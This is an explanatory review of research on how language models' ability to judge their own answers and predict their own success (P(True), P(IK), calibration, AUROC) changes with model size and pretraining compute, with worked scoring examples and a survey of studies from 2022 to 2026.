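# How language models' ability to check their own answers changes with pretraining compute

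## What does it mean for a model to check its own answers, and how is it scored?

A large language model can answer a question and then, when given the question and its answer, judge whether the answer is correct. Researchers call this self-verification. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that larger models verified their own answers better than smaller ones on almost all the tasks tested. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) conjectured that one measure of the benefit of self-verification rises linearly with the logarithm of the model's pretraining compute.

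*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) compares two models that are each right 90% of the time. If one of them assigns low confidence to its mistakes, a user can pass those cases to a person or leave them unanswered, which isn't possible with the other because its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong. Developers can also use a reliable self-check to select training data, by sampling many answers from a model, keeping those that pass the model's own check, and training the model on them. Song and colleagues point out that other sources of labels are limited. Labels from people are expensive and may carry little signal where the model outperforms people, and whoever owns the strongest model has no stronger one to do the labelling.

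That shortage also makes self-checking a safety question. Kadavath and colleagues wanted models that report their confidence honestly, and they worried about systems whose answers nobody could check directly because the systems have knowledge or insight that people lack. Self-checking should become more useful as models grow if it improves with scale at least as fast as answering does. If it lags behind, a growing share of the remaining mistakes will be ones that self-checking fails to catch.

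### Pretraining compute

A model receives text as tokens, which may be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or spaces. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands, software converts the scores into probabilities, and a procedure called the decoder picks one token (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026, *The Token Not Taken*). That token joins the text and the step repeats. The numbers inside the model that determine the scores are called parameters. In pretraining, developers run the model over a vast body of text and repeatedly adjust the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

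Researchers count the arithmetic this takes in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, and they usually estimate the total as

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Running the model forward over one token costs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward to find out how each parameter should change costs about twice as much again, which gives the six operations per parameter and token in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Meta's largest Llama 3 model, for example, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pretrained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, the same figure that Meta gives in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

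The simple formula gives a rough estimate. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) counts the compute for each component of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and gets 1.12 times the formula's result. An error of that size hardly matters when the models being compared differ by factors of ten or a thousand. Because these differences are so large, graphs put compute on a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold increase covers the same distance. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for any one token, so the usual practice is to count only the active ones. For example, *UberWeb* (2026) lists Trinity Large with 13 billion parameters, although it has 400 billion in total.

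A larger model does not always use more pretraining compute. Qwen3-8B has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. The larger of the two models in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) has four times as many parameters but was pretrained on only 5.5 trillion tokens, which took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. In other studies, size and compute cannot be separated. Kadavath and colleagues trained models of 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, all on 850 billion tokens, so by the formula compute rises in proportion to size, from about 4 × 10²¹ to 2.7 × 10²³ FLOPs.

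### Base models, post-trained models and sampling

A model fresh from pretraining, called a base model, only continues text, so it may well follow a question with another question. Post-training is the training that developers do afterwards. It can use instructions paired with good replies, people's preferences between replies, or reinforcement learning that rewards correct solutions to problems. Meta released each size of Llama 3 as both a base model and a post-trained model, and named the post-trained versions Instruct. Ettinger and colleagues post-trained one kind of base model into a Think version, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, and an Instruct version, which answers directly.

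Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, treat base and post-trained versions as separate model families because the two often behave very differently. Song and colleagues ran their main experiments on base models alone, to keep the effects of post-training out of their measurements. However, Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data and reasoning traces into a late stage of base training, so a recent base model may already have learned some of what post-training is meant to teach.

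A base model only continues text, so experimenters have to show it what they want. In few-shot prompting, they put worked examples before the real question and leave the model's parameters unchanged. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) defined this method and tested it at scale, typically with 10 to 100 examples. One-shot prompting uses a single example, and zero-shot prompting uses only an instruction. Few-shot prompting also works for checking answers, with examples that each show a proposed answer and a verdict.

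The decoder can either take the most probable token every time or draw tokens at random according to their probabilities. A setting called the temperature, T, controls the random draw by dividing every token's score by T before the scores are converted into probabilities. If there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at T = 1, the likelier token's probability rises to 0.94 at T = 0.5 and falls to 0.67 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, that probability approaches 1, and *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) calls this limit greedy decoding. Kadavath and colleagues sampled at T = 1, whereas Song and colleagues and Lu and colleagues used T = 0.7 and also excluded the least likely tokens. These choices affect how many wrong answers there are to catch, and probably how far-fetched they are.

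### Three different questions

"Can the model check itself?" runs together at least three questions, and studies differ in which of them they ask.

One way for a model to check itself is to judge whether a particular answer is correct. Kadavath and colleagues show the model a question, such as who was the first president of the United States, followed by an answer that it gave earlier and two options, True and False. P(True) is the probability that the model assigns to the True option. The earlier answer appears in the prompt as ordinary text, and a language model typically has no explicit way to distinguish tokens it wrote from tokens supplied by others. The procedure counts as self-checking because the model produced the answer, and it doesn't require the model to recognise the answer as its own.

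A model can also predict whether it will get a question right before it has given any answer. Kadavath and colleagues call this prediction P(IK), short for "probability that I know", and train an extra output to produce it. The target is the share of the model's own sampled answers that are correct. If a model gets a question right in 20 of 30 samples, the ideal P(IK) is 0.67, whereas the ideal P(True) is 1 for each of the 20 correct answers and 0 for each of the 10 wrong ones. Unlike P(True), which concerns a fact about the world, P(IK) concerns the model, although a model could do quite well at it merely by recognising which questions are hard for everyone.

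Another way to score checking is to measure whether acting on it makes the answers better. Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question, had the model check each one once, and compared the accuracy of the answers that passed with that of all the answers. They call the difference the generation–verification gap, and they also use a relative form that accounts for how much room for improvement each question leaves. A good P(True) doesn't guarantee a large gap, because filtering can't improve accuracy on a question whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong, however well the model judges them.

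### Scoring a check on 100 answers

A hypothetical model answers 100 questions once each and gets 60 right. It then assigns a P(True) to every answer. The example uses only four values of P(True) to keep the arithmetic short.

| P(True) | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 27 | 3 | 90% |
| 0.7 | 12 | 8 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 15 | 15 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 6 | 14 | 30% |
| All | 60 | 40 | 60% |

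Discrimination is how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Calibration is how closely the scores match the fraction of answers that are right. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it scores at 0.7 are right. Each measure below captures discrimination, calibration, or a mixture of the two.

The simplest way to use the scores is to accept every answer above a cut-off, say 0.5. That accepts 39 right answers and 11 wrong ones. The true positive rate is the share of right answers that the check accepts, 39/60 = 0.65. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, 11/40 = 0.275. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, 39/50 = 0.78. Lu and colleagues subtract the model's plain accuracy from precision and call the result verifier gain, here 0.78 − 0.60 = 0.18. It estimates how much accuracy would rise if one kept sampling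 answers until the check accepted one.

With a for the model's accuracy, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate, the quantities fit together as

precision = a × TPR / (a × TPR + (1 − a) × FPR).

By this formula, precision and gain depend on a model's accuracy as well as on how well it checks, which makes models of different strength hard to compare. If the two rates stay at 0.65 and 0.275 but accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, precision climbs to 0.96 and the gain shrinks from 18 points to under 6, even though the checking is exactly as good as before. The share of correct verdicts can mislead even more, as Lu and colleagues warn. In the table it is 68%, from 39 right answers accepted and 29 wrong ones rejected. A check that accepts every answer from a model with 95% accuracy gives 95% correct verdicts but produces no gain.

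The rise from 60% to 78% may also reflect little more than the check dropping hard questions, because the model gives only one answer per question here and rejecting it removes the question from the score. The generation–verification gap avoids this problem because the filter chooses among many answers to the same question, and every question keeps its weight in the score.

All these rates depend on the cut-off. If the check accepts only the answers with a score of 0.9, the true positive rate falls to 0.45 and the false positive rate to 0.075. At a cut-off just below 0.4, they are 0.90 and 0.65. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible cut-off gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and AUROC is the area under that curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) explains AUROC more intuitively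 as a bet. If you draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one has the higher score, AUROC is how often you win. The table contains 60 × 40 = 2,400 such pairs, and the right answers win 1,800 of them, counting a tie as half a win, so AUROC is 0.75. Guessing which answer is right would give 0.5, and scoring every right answer above every wrong one would give 1. As with precision, some of the wins may come from telling easy questions from hard ones, since the two answers in a pair belong to different questions.

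Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the answers into bins by score, takes the gap between the average score and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. With one bin for each row of the table, the gaps are 0, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.20, and

ECE = 0.30 × 0 + 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.09.

ECE depends on how the bins are chosen. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, while *EpiCaR* (2026) uses bins that cover equal ranges of confidence, so ECE values from different papers may not be comparable.

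The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score given to an answer and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong answer as 0. A right answer scored at 0.9 contributes 0.01, and a wrong one contributes 0.81. The average over the whole table is 0.205. Lower is better, and giving 0.5 to every answer yields 0.25. The Brier score splits into three terms: 0.24 for the uncertainty in the outcomes (0.6 × 0.4), minus 0.048 for how far the bins differ from one another in their share of right answers, plus 0.013 for miscalibration. The first term depends only on accuracy and can outweigh the others. A weak model that gets 5% of questions right and gives 0.05 to every answer has a Brier score of about 0.05, far better than the model in the table, though it cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. Kadavath and colleagues found this on programming problems, where their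 small models nearly always failed and so easily got good Brier scores.

### Good calibration with poor discrimination, and the reverse

Two more invented models are each right on 70 answers out of 100. The first gives every answer a P(True) of 0.7, an example that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense use. Its calibration is perfect, with an ECE of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every pair of a right and a wrong answer is tied, so no cut-off can separate them. The second gives 0.99 to each of its 70 right answers and 0.90 to each of its 30 wrong ones. Its AUROC is 1, but it is badly overconfident about its mistakes, and its ECE is about 0.28 with one bin for each score. The first model has the better (lower) Brier score, 0.21 against 0.24, even though it cannot discriminate between right and wrong answers.

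With a cut-off of 0.5, the check accepts all 100 of the overconfident model's answers. The true and false positive rates are both 1, precision is 0.70 and the gain is zero, even though the model's scores perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones. Raising the cut-off to 0.95 raises precision to 1. A small set of answers with known outcomes would be enough to find that cut-off. Without such a set, an experimenter can still keep the top-scoring fraction of answers. Song and colleagues use both this kind of cut-off and fixed ones.

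Rescaling the scores can often fix their calibration, but as Sarfati and colleagues note, a rescaling that preserves their order leaves AUROC unchanged. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC for this reason, since the confidence models state in words is often on the wrong scale. Whether order or calibration matters more depends on the use. Someone picking the best of 128 answers needs only the order, while a clinic that will act on an answer only if it has a 95% chance of being right needs accurate probabilities.

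## Do larger models judge their own answers better after giving them?

Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic claim that larger models judge their own answers better after giving them. They studied four base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, each pretrained on the same number of tokens. They approached self-checking in three stages, starting with questions that came with ready-made answers and ending with each model judging answers it had written.

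### From ready-made answers to the model's own

The first stage used multiple-choice questions with lettered options, many of them from BIG Bench, a large public collection of tests for language models. The model answered with a letter, and the probabilities it gave to (A), (B) and (C) served as its confidence in each option. Using letters keeps the model from splitting its probability among several wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". In this format, calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and the largest model's probabilities came close to the actual frequencies. This was true even on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and on LogiQA, a set of logic problems on which the models did badly. Accuracy and calibration error showed no noticeable correlation across the BIG Bench tasks, which is some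 evidence that the larger models' calibration did not come only from getting more answers right.

A model can answer a multiple-choice question by comparing the options and favouring the least bad one, without any indication of whether that option is right. The models also did much worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the choices. In the second stage, Kadavath and colleagues therefore took the right answer to each question and one random wrong option, and asked the models to label each separately as True or False. The largest model was well calibrated here too, except at the extremes, where it was overconfident. Accuracy and calibration again improved with size.

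Only the third stage is self-verification. The models answered questions from five sources and then gave a P(True) for their own answers:

- TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions
- Lambada, passages with the last word missing
- arithmetic problems
- GSM8k, school-level word problems for which the model writes out a full solution
- HumanEval, short Python functions that have to pass a set of tests

Judging its own answers should be harder for a model than the second stage, because a wrong option picked at random may be absurd, whereas the model has already given its own wrong answer a fair amount of probability. The first results supported this. Without worked examples from the same task, P(True) was typically close to 50% and poorly calibrated. Twenty examples gave reasonable calibration but improved AUROC much less. Performance on the short-answer tasks improved further when the prompt also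 showed several of the model's other answers to the same question.

### What improved with size

In almost all cases, the larger models were better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Kadavath and colleagues plot AUROC against model size in an appendix. In the main text, they use histograms of P(True), Brier scores, and a comparison of a model's overall accuracy with its accuracy on the answers to which it gave a P(True) above 0.5. The largest model was far more accurate on those answers than overall, and this gap grew with model size.

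Brier scores, however, did not fall as the models grew on HumanEval, GSM8k and arithmetic, because the Brier score, as described earlier, is misleadingly low for models that are almost always wrong. A larger model can therefore check its answers better and still have a worse Brier score. For example, a small model that writes 100 programs, 2 of which work, and gives each a P(True) of 0.02 has a Brier score of about 0.02. A larger model gets 30 of the 100 right. It gives a P(True) of 0.6 to 40 programs, 24 of which work, and 0.1 to the other 60, 6 of which work. This model is perfectly calibrated, its AUROC is 0.79, and keeping only the programs above 0.5 doubles its accuracy from 30% to 60%, but its Brier score is 0.15, more than seven times the small model's.

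Calibration curves have the same weakness, because the smaller models could be well calibrated on these three tasks just by giving nearly every answer a low probability. AUROC is therefore the safest of the paper's measures for comparing how well models of different sizes judge their answers, since a model that gives every answer the same P(True) scores only 0.5, however rarely it is right.

### Did checking improve faster than answering?

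Kadavath and colleagues inferred that "verification improves faster than generation quality in this context". They reasoned that a larger model writes better answers, so its remaining mistakes should be harder to spot. If self-checking still helps more as models grow, they argued, it must be improving faster than answering. They connected this with the familiar idea that checking a solution is often easier than finding one.

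The growing gap between overall accuracy and accuracy above the cut-off is weak evidence that larger models judge their own answers better. Suppose a checker accepts 65% of right answers and 27.5% of wrong ones. If the model's accuracy is 5%, 11% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 6 percentage points. If the model's accuracy rises to 40% and the checker stays the same, 61% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 21 points. The gap can therefore widen without any improvement in judging when accuracy starts near zero, as it did for the small models on the harder tasks.

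The AUROC results are stronger evidence that larger models judge their own answers better. Smaller models' answers were easier for checkers of every size to judge, so each larger model had a harder set of answers to check and still usually did better. This supports the claim that judging improved enough to outweigh the added difficulty. It doesn't establish that judging improved faster than answering, because AUROC and accuracy don't share a common scale. The trend is also based on four models from a single series and five sources of questions, and the paper calls its observations about capability trends "limited in power and scope".

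### Answering, judging and criticising on one scale

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues had proposed such a scale a month earlier in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They fine-tuned five OpenAI models to summarise the parts of a passage about a given topic, to give a yes-or-no verdict on whether a summary has flaws, and to write a critique that points out a flaw. The verdict is similar to P(True), but these models learned it from tens of thousands of labelled examples, whereas Anthropic's base models were only prompted for it.

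They then compared three ways of getting an answer from the same model:

- G, for generator, is the quality of a single sampled answer.
- D, for discriminator, is the quality of the answer that the model's own verdict score favours out of two.
- C, for critique, is the quality of the answer that looks better out of two once the model has criticised both and a person has judged how valid and severe the critiques are.

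All three measure answer quality, so they can be subtracted from one another. The GD gap, D − G, is the improvement from having the model judge its own answers, and the GC gap, C − G, is the improvement from having it criticise them. The CD gap, D − C, is positive if choosing answers using the model's verdicts gives better answers than choosing them using its critiques. Saunders and colleagues interpreted a positive CD gap as a sign of flaws that a model can detect but doesn't put into words.

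One of their measures of quality was the win rate against a single sampled answer from the same model. G is then 50% by definition for a model of any size. A perfect judge choosing between two answers would reach 75%, because half the time it chooses the single answer itself, which counts as a tie, or half a win, and the rest of the time its choice wins. Both answers are always to the same question, so recognising that a question is hard doesn't raise a model's score, whereas it can raise the AUROC that Kadavath and colleagues used.

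The GD and GC gaps were positive throughout, except where a model could not do the task at all. On the summaries, according to the paper, they "may be slightly increasing" with scale. When the model chose among more than two answers, the benefit of its verdicts again seemed to grow slightly with size, but the benefit of its critiques did not. The GD gap should widen noticeably if checking improves clearly faster than answering. It barely widened, so this test, the more direct of the two, gave that idea only weak support.

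The CD gap on summaries was positive and roughly constant across the models. So although larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own work, choosing summaries by critique remained worse than choosing by verdict, by about the same margin. Saunders and colleagues also tested four artificial tasks in which a program could determine the right answer. The gap was positive on 3-SAT, where the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. It was negative on adding six-digit numbers, putting words in alphabetical order and RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions, so choosing by critique gave better answers on those three tasks. The gap may have fallen with model size on most of the artificial tasks, but it rose on RACE.

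A negative gap seems odd, since a model that can name the wrong digit in a sum should be able to say that the sum is wrong. It probably results from how Saunders and colleagues measured C. A program checked every critique against the truth and threw out the wrong ones, so a model could guess that a certain digit was wrong without its bad guesses counting, but nobody checked its verdicts this way. The researchers suspected that the negative gaps would disappear if the model also had to assess its own critiques, but they didn't test this on the artificial tasks.

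Their results are also hard to relate to compute. The five models had different pretraining data, so the graphs rank them by how well they predicted held-out examples after fine-tuning, and give no parameter counts or FLOPs. The human ratings of the summaries were also fallible. In a separate experiment on longer passages, unaided readers found something to criticise in 54% of the best model's summaries, while readers who could see the model's critiques did so in 78%. Unaided raters may therefore miss flaws that a strong model can hide.

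### P(True) in newer models

Both studies are from 2022 and used models far weaker than today's. Three studies from 2026 measured P(True) in newer models of different sizes, and their results conflict.

The most direct contradiction comes from Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*. They had five post-trained models each write one answer per question with greedy decoding, then give a one-letter verdict on that answer. The questions came from TruthfulQA, MMLU (exam questions on many subjects) and MedMCQA (medical entrance exam questions). The table gives each model's accuracy, followed by the AUROC of its P(True).

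| Model | TruthfulQA | MMLU | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 65%, 0.71 | 56%, 0.62 | 42%, 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60%, 0.51 | 60%, 0.51 | 40%, 0.50 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61%, 0.73 | 48%, 0.66 | 31%, 0.67 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48%, 0.71 | 38%, 0.67 | 19%, 0.67 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 36%, 0.57 | 35%, 0.67 | 20%, 0.65 |

Accuracy mostly falls from the top of the table to the bottom, but AUROC doesn't. On the medical questions, the 3-billion-parameter Ministral was right half as often as GPT-4.1 but judged its own answers about as well. Kapikiran and colleagues conclude that reliable self-assessment doesn't require a highly capable model.

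The comparison is a poor test of scale, though, because the five models come from five families with different data and post-training, and OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4.1. GPT-OSS-120B has 120 billion parameters but uses only about 5 billion for any one token, fewer than Qwen3.5-9B. Its P(True) is also no better than chance on any of the three sets, even though the probability it gave to its own wording separated right medical answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.74. The model evidently had information about correctness that its one-letter verdict did not reflect.

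The scoring raises doubts too, because the prompt asked whether an answer was "factual, informative, unbiased, and safe" rather than whether it was correct. The answering template also has no separate place for multiple-choice options. If the models didn't see the options, that would explain why GPT-4.1 scored only 56% on MMLU. A question such as "which of the following is true?" has no single right answer without its options. Judgments of answers to such questions would pull every model's AUROC towards 0.5, perhaps most for the stronger models, because these questions would make up a larger share of their apparent mistakes.

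Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, makes a cleaner comparison, between Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, the AUROC of P(True) was 0.77 for the smaller model and 0.89 for the larger. A user who selects answers by P(True) and tolerates errors in 10% of those accepted could accept 46% of the larger model's answers but only 10% of the smaller model's, although some of that difference comes from the larger model's higher accuracy (60% against 49%). On TruthfulQA, the AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.67 with one wording of the prompt and from 0.62 to 0.67 with another.

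This agrees with the 2022 result, with some qualifications. The models picked the option whose text had the highest probability, averaged over its tokens, rather than writing their own answers, so the test falls between the second and third stages of Kadavath and colleagues. Phalod also compared P(True) with confidence measures that don't require asking the model a second question. One, based on the total probability of the option's text, also improved with size, from 0.69 to 0.75 on ARC-Challenge and from 0.63 to 0.74 on TruthfulQA. On TruthfulQA it beat P(True) in both Qwen models. Part of the improvement with size may therefore come from a general sharpening of the model's probabilities, which affects P(True) and other measures.

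The result for a third model in the study, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, is weak evidence about whether size helps. The model is slightly larger than the bigger Qwen model, yet the AUROC of its P(True) on ARC-Challenge was 0.46, a little worse than guessing. However, it got only 28% of those questions right, and guessing among four options would give about 25%. It was trained to reason at length before answering, and the test didn't allow that. A model that can't use its knowledge in a given format is unlikely to judge its answers well in that format.

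*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of sizes within families: Qwen2.5 at 7 and 72 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion, and GPT-OSS at 20 and 120 billion. It measured calibration rather than AUROC, using P(True) and two other confidence measures on five sets of questions. The larger models often seemed better calibrated, but much of the advantage came from their higher accuracy. For example, suppose two models both give 0.8 confidence to every answer, and one is right 50% of the time and the other 75%. The second has a lower calibration error (0.05 against 0.30) and a lower Brier score (0.19 against 0.34) only because it gets more answers right.

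To remove this effect, Yang and colleagues compared each pair of models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong. In another version, they reweighted the more accurate model's answers until its share of right answers matched the other's. The larger models' advantage shrank markedly. With P(True), the model that had seemed better calibrated was worse calibrated in up to 53% of comparisons, depending on the calibration measure and the matching method. These results don't affect the AUROC findings from 2022 or from Phalod, but they weaken any argument that relies on P(True) becoming better calibrated as models grow.

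### Confidence stated in words

Many recent studies have a model state its confidence as a number or decide whether to keep its answer, instead of measuring the probability it assigns to "True". These studies cover more and newer models than the P(True) studies.

*SELFDOUBT* (2026) tested several confidence signals in reasoning models from Qwen3-4B to GPT-OSS-120B and found that AUROC generally rose with size. The AUROC of the paper's own signal rose from 0.77 to 0.84, and that of stated confidence also improved, from a lower starting point. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) tested 33 models on MMLU and found that AUROC rose over several generations of Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google Gemma models. This is weaker evidence about scale, because new generations usually have different data and post-training as well as more compute.

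In the remaining results, larger models were not consistently better at judging their answers. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, let 20 models keep or withdraw each answer after giving it, and measured how much more often they withdrew wrong answers than right ones. On the calibration part of the test, this gap shrank with size among the Qwen models, grew within the GPT-5.4 family and stayed flat in Gemma. Across all 20 models, the ranking by accuracy was largely the reverse of the ranking by sensitivity to mistakes.

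In *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (Woo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 13 models wrote two answers to each question, chose the better one and stated their confidence in the choice. Adding a 32-billion-parameter model and Claude 3.5 Haiku to a group of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters improved the choices only modestly. Stated confidence barely differed between right and wrong choices, averaging 0.005 higher for right ones on a scale from 0 to 1. However, a choice counted as right if a panel of three other language models preferred the same answer. When both answers are correct, or both are wrong, that preference may have little to do with correctness.

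Self-judgment is also harder to measure in the strongest models, because they can make few or no mistakes. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) tested each model on 108 multiple-choice trials. AUROC was 0.92 for GPT-5 and 0.64 for the smaller GPT-5-nano, but in the older GPT-4.1 family the smallest model, nano, scored 0.87 and the larger mini 0.79. With so few trials, a few mistakes can change these figures substantially. GPT-5.5 made no mistakes, so its AUROC is undefined because there are no wrong answers to compare with the right ones.

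## Do larger models know better in advance which questions they can answer?

Among models trained to predict whether they will answer a question correctly, larger ones predict better. The trend is less consistent when researchers read the prediction from a model's internal state, and less consistent still when they simply ask the model for its odds of success. Here the model has only the question, whereas for P(True) it also has an answer to inspect. A good advance prediction would let a system pass a question to a stronger model, fetch a source or decline to answer without first generating an answer it would discard.

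### Training a model to predict its own success

Kadavath and colleagues considered two ways of getting P(IK) from their models. In the first, the model writes its confidence as a percentage, in steps of ten. They hoped worked examples would improve this version on new tasks, but they saw no major gains in early experiments and set it aside. In the second, they added a value head, a small extra output that converts the model's internal state at the last token of the question into a probability. Unlike P(True), which needs only a prompt, this version of P(IK) needs training, because a new value head outputs meaningless numbers.

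The training went as follows:

1. The model answered each trivia question 30 times. Ten worked examples in the prompt kept the answers in a format that a program could grade by comparing text.
2. Each answer became one training example, made up of the question and a label: "I know" if the answer was right and "I don't know" if it was wrong. A question with 20 right answers therefore appeared 20 times with the first label and 10 times with the second.
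3. The researchers trained the head to predict the labels and adjusted all the model's other parameters at the same time.

The repeated copies do the work of a fractional label. If a share s of the answers to a question is right and the head predicts p, the average loss on that question is

L(p) = −s ln p − (1 − s) ln(1 − p).

Its derivative, −s/p + (1 − s)/(1 − p), is zero when p = s, so the best prediction is the share s. The head isn't given the answers, so it must predict the share from features of the question or of how the model processes it.

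A high share of correct answers doesn't always indicate knowledge. In an example Kadavath and colleagues credit to the researcher Owain Evans, a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 would be right about three times in four by picking at random. Training a model to predict P(IK) also changes the whole model, so P(IK) shows what a model can learn to predict about itself, which may be more than the original model could report.

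### Larger models did better on new tasks, but their probabilities were often wrong

The main test was whether a model trained on trivia alone could predict its success on other kinds of question. Kadavath and colleagues compared model sizes on three tasks: Lambada, arithmetic and a set of Python functions collected from GitHub. AUROC generally rose with size on all three. They tested only the 52-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, because the problems were so difficult. The table gives that model's results after training on trivia alone and after training on four tasks. A question counts as known if more than half of the sampled answers were right.

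| Test questions | AUROC, trivia alone | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, trivia alone | Brier score, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Lambada | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The first four rows are the training tasks, so only GSM8K is new to the model under both kinds of training. AUROC on GSM8K rose from 0.624 to 0.752, which suggests that more varied training helps a model predict its success on unfamiliar questions. The other improvements mostly reflect training on the task itself.

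A model trained only on trivia separated the arithmetic problems it could solve from the ones it couldn't with an AUROC of 0.928. This score looks the most impressive, but the problems range from adding one-digit numbers to multiplying three-digit ones, so it is easy to tell which are harder. On Lambada, where the difficulty of a passage is much less obvious, the AUROC was only 0.606.

Calibration transferred to new tasks less well than discrimination did. On trivia, the larger models were very well calibrated and the smallest had larger errors. On new tasks, P(IK) was often far off, usually too low. The 52B model gave nearly every Lambada passage a low P(IK), and its Brier score of 0.431 was much worse than the 0.25 it would have got from a constant prediction of 0.5. Training on four tasks fixed this for Lambada, but on GSM8K it turned underconfidence into overconfidence. P(IK) could therefore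 be used to rank a new kind of question with some success, but a user would need a set of graded answers to find out how often the model is right when P(IK) is 0.3.

P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a relevant article, although the training had used no such material. For a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the 52B model's P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt began with an encyclopedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. Across TriviaQA, short articles raised the average P(IK) more than long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in a short article.

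The researchers gave the model hints from worked solutions to GSM8K problems. Showing more of a hint generally raised P(IK). Misleading hints, taken from the model's own failed solutions, produced lower values than good hints but still partly fooled the model. Hints from a different problem lowered P(IK).

### Self-knowledge, or a sense of how hard a question is?

These results don't show whether P(IK) reflects what the model itself knows or only how hard a question is in general. Questions with the answer attached are easier for everybody, and so are sums with fewer digits. P(IK) could improve with size even if it only estimated general difficulty, because a larger model may estimate difficulty more accurately.

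Kadavath and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with two 12B models of the same design but different pretraining data. Model A was trained four times on a high-quality dataset, while model B was trained once on the same dataset mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. Each learned P(IK) from its own record on TriviaQA. The researchers then looked only at test questions that exactly one model answered correctly, 650 for model A and 826 for model B.

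| Test questions | Average P(IK) from A | Average P(IK) from B |
|---|---|---|
| Only A was right | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| Only B was right | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model gave a higher average P(IK) to the questions that only it got right. If both were estimating the same general difficulty, they should agree about which group of questions is harder, so P(IK) does contain something specific to the model. It doesn't contain much, because the differences are about 6 percentage points and A's average was below 0.5 even on the questions that only A could answer.

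The result also has a less interesting possible explanation. Each head learned from its own model's record, so it might simply have picked up which subjects that model was good at. In the same way, a teacher who has marked a pupil's tests for a year can predict that the pupil will do well in history and badly in chemistry without knowing what the pupil is thinking.

The second experiment tested this better because it also trained each model on the other's record. After training, A and B predicted A's success equally well, with an AUROC of 0.863. In predicting B's success, B scored 0.872 and A scored 0.846. These results could reflect a small benefit from predicting oneself plus a small general advantage for B. If the two effects simply add up, each is worth about 0.013 of AUROC, because they reinforce each other on B's record and cancel out on A's. That is a rough guess from only two models,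 but each model clearly predicted the other's success nearly as well as the other model predicted its own.

### Can another model make the same prediction?

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with much larger models, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU. When the predictor was given the question and the answer to be judged, Qwen was better at predicting the success of both models, probably because it could answer more of the questions correctly itself. When the predictor was given only the question, Qwen and Llama did about equally well at predicting either model's success.

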